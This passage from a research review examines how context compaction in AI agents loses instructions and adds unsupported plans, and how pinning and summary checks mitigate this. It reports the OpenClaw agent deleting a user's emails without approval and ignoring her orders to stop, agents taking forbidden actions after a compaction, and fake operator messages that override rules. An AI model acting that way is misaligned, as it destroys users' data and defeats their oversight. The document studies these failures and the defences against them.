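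Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the model to choose when to compact. They tested it once with its requests to compact carried out and once with them ignored and the history kept. Compaction gave an advantage of 1.9 points with a spending limit of $4.00 per task, and 19.9 points with a limit of $0.10. Most of the benefit therefore came from lower cost, since a shorter context lets an agent take more steps for the same money. The comparison may also favor compaction a little, because training had accustomed the model to working from its own summaries.

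The choice of limit helps explain why this result differs so much from CompAct-Bench's. If a test limits the number of actions, rereading uses up the allowance but a long context does not. Under a spending limit, each step uses more of the budget when the context is long. A spending limit better matches the situation of someone who pays for an agent by the token, though a user waiting for an answer may care more about the number of steps.

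Anthropic reported much larger gains for its own products in 2025. Context editing, which automatically clears old tool results, improved performance by 29% on the company's internal set of search tasks. Adding its memory tool, which lets a model keep notes in files, raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks where they would otherwise have run out of context.

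These figures come from the vendor that sells the features, and outsiders can't check them. As AI Engineer points out, the announcement omits the baseline score, the sample size and whether the 39% is relative or absolute. From a baseline of 40%, it could mean a rise to 56% or to 79%. The web search test also measures something different from the other studies. It shows that agents do better when old results are cleared than when they run out of room, but not how they would have done if the whole history had fit.

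### Losses over many compactions

None of these results shows how an agent would fare after the 15 compactions of the 1,000-step task described earlier. CompAct-Bench compacts each history once. In *The Complexity Trap*, a run of 52 turns would have reached its second summary only at the end. Losses can build up over a longer task because, as Jiang and colleagues describe, each new summary is based partly on the previous one.

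In that task, a detail with an independent 95% chance of surviving each compaction had a 46% chance of surviving all 15. If an agent needs five such details, and each survives independently of the others, it has about a 2% chance of keeping all five.

With the 69% that summaries preserved in CompAct-Bench, the same calculation gives 0.4% after 15 compactions. Real summaries usually have more room than those did, but the figure is also so low because the calculation leaves out several things:

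- **Some details are safer than others.** Suppose that half of them always survive and the other half have a 90% chance each time. The average for one compaction is still 95%, but after 15 compactions about 60% remain, because the fragile details disappear early and the safe ones stay.
- **Details can be lost together.** A summarizer that runs short of space may drop a whole topic. If the five details in the example always stood or fell together, the agent would keep all of them 46% of the time.
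- **A detail can become less safe with age.** The reason for rejecting a date library looks important just after the attempt. Five hundred steps later it may look like clutter, even if the agent is about to consider the same library again.

The calculation also ignores that an agent can recover some lost details from the files or by running the tests again.

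## Do instructions and safety rules survive?

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's emails in bulk, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". When it started deleting messages, she told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and killed its processes.

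Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction at that point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. The summary does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check her explanation.

A lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop, though the harness may not have passed them to the model while it was busy. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". This is weak evidence against her explanation that the instruction was lost, because her question had just restated the rule. Windows Central's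 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether such a failure can happen the way Yue described. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

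The summary dropped the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule survived (8%). Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule accounts for more than half of the deletions. Some of the rest may come from how the summaries described the task, since at least one turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam emails.

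### The Governance Decay experiments

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after a compaction. Each test has three parts:

1. A message states a rule, such as never to send email outside the company.
2. A series of harmless tasks fills the context, and the harness compacts it.
3. A new request asks for something the rule forbids, such as emailing a draft contract to an outside lawyer.

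The request contains all the information the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing details. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call would have the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action in three of those conditions:

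| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full history | Rule stated, then one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rule. Chen suggests that the summary leaves out the rule while making the pending request look normal. But each rate comes from 27 runs, and the differences are six runs for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so they could easily be due to chance.

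A separate model then judged whether the rule was still in the compacted context. This analysis covered 405 runs with five of the models, including some where Chen had added text meant to get the rule dropped. The agent never took the forbidden action in the 90 runs where the rule survived, but took it in 38% of the 315 runs where it didn't. A keyword search for the rule, covering runs with all seven models, gave similar rates of 1% and 43%.

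Losing the rule doesn't make a violation certain, because an agent without a rule falls back on its usual behavior, which is often acceptable. If s is the chance that the rule survives, v_kept the violation rate when it does and v_lost the rate when it doesn't, the overall rate is

s × v_kept + (1 − s) × v_lost.

In these runs s was 90/405, or about 0.22, which gives 0.22 × 0 + 0.78 × 0.38, or about 30%.

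The split alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because a summary that drops the rule may be worse in other ways. Chen therefore gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model took the forbidden action 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero. It was also zero with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This is good evidence that the missing rule was the cause, at least for this model. The uncompacted history was far too short to show much about the effect of length.

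In the other ablation, Chen had three models write summaries and then gave each summary to all three as the acting agent. Each cell below shows the violation rate over 15 runs:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's perfect score in the main test seems to come from its good summaries, because it broke the rule in about half of the runs when it had to act on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent, but the table shows that both matter a lot. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in only 5.

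This is a reason to be careful about using a smaller model to write summaries, which Inspect allows. Even an agent that reliably follows rules can't follow one that the summarizer left out.

### Which rules are most at risk

Five of Chen's nine rules are specific to an organization. They forbid emailing outsiders, writing in a language other than English, sending status reports by email, deploying software outside a certain region, and spending more than $100. Compaction raised the violation rate for these rules from 0% to 50%. The other four rules are norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised their violation rate by only 6 percentage points on average. The rate rose by 14 points for deleting data on a production system and 10 points for reading a secret key, and stayed at zero for disclosing personal data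 and disabling security logs.

Compaction probably doesn't preserve the text of these norms any better. But a model trained to refuse such requests can still refuse them after the written rule is gone, because compaction changes the context but not the model's weights. A safety test that only asks for social security numbers would therefore show no problem. Yue's rule was vulnerable because deleting email is normally acceptable for an email agent.

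The rule's location also matters. Chen gave three models the organization-specific rules in four ways. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry, and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, because the harness exempted that message from compaction.

Whether a rule survives can therefore depend on the product. OpenAI's compaction reportedly keeps the exact wording of a rule that the user typed at the start, but with Anthropic's default the rule survives only if the summary repeats it.

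After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its file MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This is consistent with Chen's result for memory entries, because compaction removes only the copy in the context and leaves the file on disk intact. The rule is protected if the harness reloads the file after each compaction, or if the agent knows to reread it.

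Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same weakness in larger models on much longer tasks. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These rules are in an ordinary user message, so they survive compaction only if the summary restates them. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

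The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same whether the harness compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its goal and progress from the files, but the rules exist only in the context. In the date bug example, the project folder contains the new parser but no record of the programmer's instruction to leave the tests alone. Benchmark scores can hide this loss, since an agent that has lost the rule against using the internet might even score higher by downloading the original program.

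The study also covered real coding sessions with users, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This makes sense, since models are usually prompted to summarize the state of the work and the next steps.

### How far the evidence goes

*Governance Decay* has a single author and fairly few runs per model. A larger version, with five models and 54 runs per model in each condition, found that compaction raised violations by 37 points (95% interval 31 to 43). The overall effect is unlikely to be chance, but the ranking of the models is much less certain. The analysis of which rules survived used models as judges, and pairs of judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases.

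The summaries were also deliberately short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Summaries in real harnesses can be longer still, running to thousands of tokens, so the headline figure of 30% is close to a worst case for a single compaction of a short history.

Real histories are much longer, though, which gives the summarizer more to leave out. Wang and colleagues inserted user rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted them with ordinary summarizing prompts, among other methods. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small proprietary model, on histories of 220,000 tokens, and it kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

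The chat histories were artificial. Each joined about 128 unrelated conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as no longer in force. But few rules survived in real coding runs either. The best method kept 28.6% of the rules taken from the original GitHub issues, and many of those probably survived only because the agent had repeated them while working.

In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Chen also tried the scenarios in existing agent frameworks, with 20 runs each. LangMem's summarizing tool led to violations in 95% of runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM, even though GLM's own summaries had preserved the rule in the main test. AutoGen's buffer, which drops the oldest messages, led to violations in every run with DeepSeek.

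Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of rules survived when they compacted 10,000-token histories from one of their datasets, and that fewer survived as the histories got longer. But a harness that compacts early, while the history is still short, has to compact more often, which gives it more chances to lose a rule.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) suggests that an agent can lose a rule without breaking it. Santos-Grueiro replayed real agent histories through several context managers while artificially increasing the pressure on space. Rules in a protected position always survived, but those in the ordinary history often disappeared or were weakened. In a separate test with five models, the agent proposed no unsafe actions in 90 runs, even where the rule was missing or damaged.

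This is probably because the final request in that test was neutral, such as asking the agent to resolve a support ticket. Chen's final request asks for exactly what the rule forbids, which makes a violation much more likely. Most real requests are probably closer to neutral, but an agent may handle hundreds of them after losing a rule, and a single request that conflicts with the rule can be enough to cause a violation. Text from outside sources, such as web pages and emails, can also bias a summary against a rule.

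### Pinning

The obvious remedy is pinning, in which the harness stores each rule separately, exempts it from compaction, and puts it back into the context word for word after every compaction. Chen's version also checks that the rule is still there, and it reduced violations to 0% in all seven models.

The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also did not make the agents too cautious. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in their full history.

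Chen reports two main weaknesses. One is that an agent can't easily tell whether a later message canceling the pinned rules is genuine. When the context contained a recent fake operator message replacing the rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation only reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a full solution needs a separate, trusted channel for the operator, because anyone who can add text to the context can imitate the operator.

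The other weakness is that someone has to identify the rule first. "Never email anyone outside the company" is easy to quote and store. It is harder to pin a preference that a user has only implied, for example by making the same correction twice. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that finds the user's rules and adds them to the compacted context, and over 90% of the rules survived in each of their three main settings. Prompting the ordinary summarizer to look out for rules helped much less, with fewer than 40% surviving on the chat histories, compared with 90.3% with the extractor. A summarizer that also has to describe the work seems to give the rules too little space, however clear the prompt is.

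Pinned rules can also outgrow the space reserved for them. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was one of 16, but Santos-Grueiro tested rule sets too large to fit. In 25 of 48 overloaded cases, a harness with pinning continued with an incomplete set and gave no warning. He recommends checking before each action that the whole set fits, and stopping if it doesn't. With that check, the harness stopped in all 25 cases.

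An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context word for word. Unauthorized deletions still occurred in 13 of Wang and colleagues' 100 inbox sessions when the rule was restated, and in the goal drift experiments some agents kept pursuing the wrong goal with the right one in their system prompt. For actions that are hard to undo, having the harness enforce the rule is safer. Yue's agent could not have deleted anything without approval if its delete tool had required her confirmation.

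OpenAI describes a less rigid safeguard for its long-running model. A monitor reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. This should work even if the agent's summary omits the restriction, as long as the monitor still has the user's original words.

### Losses without compaction

Agents can also become less likely to follow rules that are still in the context. This may be why OpenAI had to train its models to remember instructions on long runs, but the company didn't say in its July 2026 account whether the harness compacted the histories. A run that lasts for days would probably exceed any context window, so compaction may have removed some of the instructions that the models seemed to forget.

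Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, avoids this ambiguity because nothing in the experiment was compacted. Twelve models worked through a simulated server failure over 5 to 25 turns. On the second turn, they read a file with eight rules about the format of their replies, three of which required something and five of which forbade something. At the end, they had to write a detailed report on the incident. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed six of the rules in that report:

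| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay as a conversation gets longer while requirements persist, but in this model only two of the five prohibitions weakened much. In Qwen 3.5, the requirement to end every reply with an audit tag held in only 33% of the reports at turn 25, while four of the five prohibitions held in at least 93%. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The results do show that a model can gradually stop following a rule that is still in its context, but whether it does depends heavily on the model and the rule.

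Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but pattern continuation could also contribute, since every reply with the incident number or bullet points gives the model an example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

Another part of the study suggests that the content of added text matters more than its length. Adding definitions of 20 cloud computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, made two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, break rules more often. Definitions of similar length for simple monitoring tools produced only 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

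Gamage recommends repeating the rules every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but none of the three experimental conditions tests this. The contexts also stayed below about 35,000 tokens. All eight rules concerned formatting, and a model may follow a rule about passwords more reliably than one about bullet points.

In the earlier formula, a longer context raises v_kept, the violation rate while the rule is still there, whereas compaction lowers s, the chance that the rule is there at all. In Chen's tests, the whole increase in violations came from compaction, because the agents never broke a rule that was still in their context, but those contexts were too short to reveal much effect of length. Gamage's tests didn't use compaction, so the whole decline came from the growing conversation.

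Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two at a realistic length. With histories of 100,000 tokens, models were less likely to follow the rules under most of the methods tested than with the full history left in place. At that length, then, losing the rule usually reduced compliance more than having to find it in a long context.

Compaction could still improve obedience if the summary kept the rule often enough. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 10% of the time with a long history, 2% of the time with a short context that contains the rule, and 40% of the time with a short context that doesn't. Compaction then reduces violations only if the rule survives at least 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured a survival rate of just 17%. Pinning the rule would reduce violations to 2%.

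## What do self-written summaries add that the history did not contain?

A summary can mislead an agent by what it adds as well as by what it leaves out. The summarizer has to describe where the task stands and usually what should happen next, and some of this may not be in the history. In the date bug example, the history contains a test report with two failures, both on leap years. A summary might add that a rounding error causes them and that the agent should rewrite the calendar function. This could be a good guess, but an agent resuming work from the summary sees it stated in the same way as the test results.

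### Is a summary a familiar input?

The argument for shortening an agent's context depends on a summary being a familiar kind of input. Its short, orderly prose does resemble that of status reports and handover notes, and its wording is typical of the model, which wrote it.

*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) provides some support, from tests in which small models answered questions about recorded agent sessions. On Claude Code sessions, Qwen 3.5 9B gave a net 16 more correct answers from the compacted version than from the full 64,000-token history. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, it gave eight fewer, which may be due to chance. A model with 1.2 billion parameters gave 38 more correct answers from the compacted version than from its full history, and 21 more than from a history cut to the same token budget, so having less to read explains less than half of the gain. But this model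 produced a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts, and the software filled in the rest by fixed rules, so the result is little evidence of whether self-written prose is familiar to the model.

The point about authorship is also weaker than it looks. The model writes the summary with the whole history in its context, but reads it later without that history. In the notation used earlier, it samples the summary m from π(m | h ⊕ q), where h is the history and q is the summarizing prompt. After compaction, m follows only the instructions I. The extra surprise on reading, averaged over the summaries the model might write, is

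E[log π(m | h ⊕ q) − log π(m | I)].

This quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and it is never negative. On average, then, a summary is at least as surprising to the model reading it as it was to the same model writing it, so a model's own words aren't automatically a familiar input. For example, the words "both failures are on leap years" are easy to predict with the test report in the context and much harder without it. Some surprise is unavoidable, since a perfectly predictable summary would contain no information.

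In the full history, the message format separates what the user asked for, what the model thought and what the tools returned. A summary combines all three in one text, which the harness may then place in a user message, as in RECAP. Developers generally train models to follow user messages and to treat tool output only as information, so a model can end up treating its own earlier guess as a user's request. Unlike a nurse, who can check a handover note with a colleague or against the patient's file, a model usually can't check a summary against the history, because the harness has removed it.

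*ReSum* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made search agents better at working with a full history, but that the benefit did not transfer to working from summaries. This is some evidence that a summary is a different kind of input and not just a shorter history, since we would otherwise expect more of the skill to carry over. However, the benefit could also have failed to transfer because the summaries lacked necessary details.

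No published study appears to have measured how unusual a compacted context is to a model. The closest studies measure changes in behavior instead. Jiang and colleagues compare the probabilities of the agent's next words with and without compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares next actions, using the distance d defined earlier, corrected for sampling noise. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each version of the context without carrying any of them out. The average distance from the full-history behavior was 0.149 when the newest material was kept word for word, 0.233 when it was summarized, and 0.289 when it was left out. Compared with leaving the material out, summarizing it preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping it word for word.

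These distances can't show whether the agent acted differently because information was missing or because the text was strange. The effect was strongest when the right way to finish was to stop, since agents working from a summary more often kept acting or added unnecessary content. A section for remaining work could easily cause this even in a summary with a familiar style, so it is a third possible explanation.

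The claim that compaction returns a model to familiar kinds of text is a guess until someone tests it. Researchers could test it directly with an open-weight model and modest resources. They could calculate the average surprise per word for the full history, the summary and a person's handover note containing the same facts. They could then rewrite the summary in other styles, keeping the facts fixed, and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

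### Entries without a source

Guanghui Min and Chen Chen collected 29 summarizing prompts from widely used agent systems for their October 2026 paper, *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps. The Codex CLI prompt calls for "clear next steps", and the prompt in Google's Gemini CLI calls for the current plan and "the IMMEDIATE next step". A summarizer that follows such a prompt reasons about the task afresh at every compaction.

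Min and Chen then examined how much of this reasoning has a source. They ran 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like messages and payments, three times each. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the summarizer, with a prompt from OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. An entry (one bullet point in a summary) counted as supported if tool output or the previous summary established it. A judge model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, labeled 26,881 entries:

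| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The paper calls the unsupported shares upper bounds because Jev often fails to recognize a source, and they may be far too high. Other models checked a sample of 150 decisions and 150 to-dos, and Jev had recognized the source for only 64.2% of the entries that had one. The paper doesn't state how many sampled entries lacked a source, but its other figures are consistent only with 53 of the 298 it could fully assess, or 18%. By the same figures, Jev had flagged about 46% as unsupported. Even if all 53 were to-dos, only about 35% of the sampled to-dos would lack a source, roughly half the share in the table.

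Almost half of the 1,384 entries for pending requests are the user's original request, which OpenClaw automatically puts first under "Pending user asks" in each of the 667 summaries. That request does not count as a source because it stays in the context anyway, so the figure for pending requests is also less alarming than it looks.

In the sample, entries without a source were correct almost as often as entries with one (90.6% compared with 92.2%). This is unsurprising because plans rarely come from tool output but can still be sensible. For example, it is sensible for the date agent to plan to fix February 29 next, although no test report contains that instruction.

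Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, and only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary. Min and Chen conclude that the summarizer keeps writing new ones. But they counted an entry as the same only if its wording was nearly identical, so they would have counted a rephrased entry as new, and more than 20.5% may have carried over.

### When the agent carries out the summary

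The agent failed in 44 of its 270 runs. Min and Chen excluded nine of these failures because the task's official solution confuses seconds with minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Tool output supported four of these entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The agent has to find out which movies the friend asked for, pick those titles from a note, and send them. The summary reduces this to a single to-do: "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message." It keeps the recipient, the format and the app, but omits the limit on which titles to send. The agent then sends every title in the note, including those the friend did not want.

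The user's request was still in the context word for word, so the agent could have noticed that the summary differed from it. The agent followed the summary instead, perhaps because a specific next step needs less interpretation than a vague request.

In 15 of the 29 failures, the summary changed the meaning of a constraint, as here. In five others, it included a deliverable the user had not requested. For example, one user asked only for a refund, but the summary added a to-do to "verify and report" the transaction. The agent submitted the transaction's number as an answer, although the task expected none. The three contradicted entries included a wrong amount for one roommate's payments.

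The summary entries may not have caused the 29 failures. A summary that lists the next steps will match much of what the agent does next even in successful runs, for which the paper gives no comparable figure. The failures also aren't independent, since nine of the 35 come from variants of a single task. When the researchers counted each task type and kind of failure only once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry.

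### Source-Judged Compaction

Removing the unsupported entries is a better test of whether they cause harm. Min and Chen do this with a filter called Source-Judged Compaction, which runs after every compaction:

1. The summarizer writes its usual summary, and the filter splits it into entries.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the most relevant passages in the tool output.
3. Jev receives all the entries with these passages and the previous summary. For each entry, it estimates the probability that some of the information came from one of those sources.
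4. The filter deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they were.

The filter never adds or rewrites anything. The researchers tested it on 168 other AppWorld tasks and 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs:

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary |
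|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains over ordinary summaries range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. In the first three rows, the filter recovered between 39% and 72% of the performance lost to compaction. In the last row, the agent already did slightly better with a summary than with its full history, and the gain of 2.1 points amounts to only two tasks. The average success rate improved less than this stricter measure, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and falling by 1.0 in the other.

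The filter helps even though unsupported entries are right about as often as supported ones, probably because deleting a correct plan does little harm. The agent can work that plan out again from the original request, whereas a wrong plan can ruin the run. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line from the log in two of three runs. When the filter removed that decision from the summary, the agent went back to the request and correctly changed the answer for meditation to "no" in all three runs.

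The benefit of filtering depends on the judge. When the summarizer judged its own entries, it deleted a similar share, but results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings. It was also less consistent than Jev. When the same requests were repeated five times, its answer changed for 8.6% of the entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. These results are a reason to doubt that prompting a model to clean up its own summary is enough.

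The filter can also do harm. In one case, it removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the request, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

More importantly, the method is safe only if the original request stays in the context. With Anthropic's default compaction, a request in an ordinary message survives only in the summary, and this filter might delete it because it has no source. It could also delete a rule that the user added halfway through, such as leaving the tests folder alone. Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations the filter would have to treat earlier user messages as sources, but they have not tested this.

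The tests also used much shorter histories than those compacted in real use. The harness compacted at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench. Even the full histories peaked at an average of 7,000 to 14,000 tokens, which few real harnesses would have compacted.

### Context poisoning and context collapse

Some errors persist through many rewrites. Breunig defines context poisoning as an error getting into the context, where the model repeatedly refers to it. He takes the term from the Gemini 2.5 technical report's account of the agent that played Pokémon.

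The agent's harness made such errors hard to remove. It summarized the agent's actions every 100 turns, compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept the agent's goals in a separate list. If a false belief got into both the goals and the summary, each could make the other look correct. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the game every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but it read the same context and introduced some false beliefs itself.

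In the original game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini several times mistakenly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it. This error came from the model's training, not from a summary, but a summary can prolong such an error because "find the tea" looks like a conclusion from earlier play. For the second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard its prior knowledge of the game. This seems to have prevented several such errors, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

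Source-Judged Compaction would offer only partial protection here. The game's output never mentions tea, so the filter should delete the goal from the summary. But the filter also accepts the previous summary as a source, so if Jev wrongly lets the goal through once, the previous summary will support it at every later compaction.

Rewriting can also destroy a lot of correct information in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. In their example, an agent kept notes on how to do AppWorld tasks, and a model rewrote all of the notes at each step. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

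This is a single case, and the notes covered many tasks instead of the history of one. A similar collapse could happen in ordinary compaction, because summary length varies so much between runs. OpenClaw also prompts its summarizer to condense the previous summary again instead of preserving it word for word.

Zhang and colleagues avoid collapse by never letting a model rewrite all the notes at once. They store the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed the agent. A model proposes a few additions or changes, ordinary code merges them into the list, and another step removes near-duplicates. Their system, which also makes other changes, scored 10.6% higher on average than strong alternatives on agent tasks.

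A list like this can't vanish in a single step, but a false item may last as long as a true one. The counts could help find harmful items, although an agent that never discovers why it failed won't know which item caused the failure.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

An ordinary harness has no easy way to notice a bad summary. Once the summary has replaced the history, the agent's actions will be consistent with it, errors included. The system in *Slipstream* (May 2026) gets around this by letting the agent continue with its full history while the summarizer works:

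1. When the context reaches the trigger, the summarizer starts on the history and the agent carries on as before.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge model compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the agent is pursuing the work that the summary lists as open, and whether the summary contains the facts that the agent is relying on.
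4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the harness replaces the old history with it and adds the new steps word for word. Otherwise, the system first repairs the summary with the help of the judge's diagnosis.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had three candidates in a search, Tom, Declan and Brian. It had partly verified Tom, who was the right answer, but the summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent turned to Declan and never came back to Tom. With its full history, the agent would have gone on checking Tom, and the judge could have seen that he was missing from the summary.

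Omissions like this made up about 90% of the compaction failures the researchers found. The rest included additions. In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and following it broke the program.

Slipstream solved more problems than ordinary compaction in tests with two open models of 9 and 36 billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, where the smaller model went from solving 22.0% of the problems to 30.8%. Tasks also took 11.3% to 39.7% less time because the agent no longer had to wait for the summarizer.

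A version without the judge saved nearly as much time but was only about as accurate as ordinary compaction. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from checking and repairing the summaries. The judge doesn't have to be a strong model, since judges with 2 and 3 billion parameters still produced gains of 4.8 to 9.8 points in coding.

The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries in coding and 1.0% to 3.5% in web research, but such rates can still affect many runs when the harness compacts often. At 7% per compaction, for example, a run with five compactions has a 30% chance of at least one repair. In coding, the harness compacted at just 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Harnesses that compact less often have fewer bad summaries to repair, so they may gain less. The main comparison in *Slipstream* also has no full-history condition, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from compaction the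 method repairs.

The judge's scoring rule is also rather lenient. It averages a mark for the plan and a mark for the facts, so a summary with 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts gets a 7 and passes. But under the judge's instructions, a 4 means that some key information is missing, which could confuse the agent.

### What each check can catch

The two methods compare the summary with different things. Source-Judged Compaction looks back at the tool output and the previous summary, while Slipstream looks ahead at a few steps of work. They therefore catch different faults:

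| Entry or omission | Source-Judged Compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|
| An invented plan or altered request | Usually deletes it | Can repair it if the agent is following a different plan |
| A correct plan without a source | Often deletes it | Usually keeps it |
| A missing fact that the agent needs at once | Can't restore it | Can restore it |
| A missing fact that the agent needs much later | Can't restore it | Usually misses it |
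| A wrong conclusion from a real result | Usually keeps it | Can repair it if the agent doesn't share the mistake |
| A false belief that the agent already holds | Deletes it if no source supports it | Usually keeps it |

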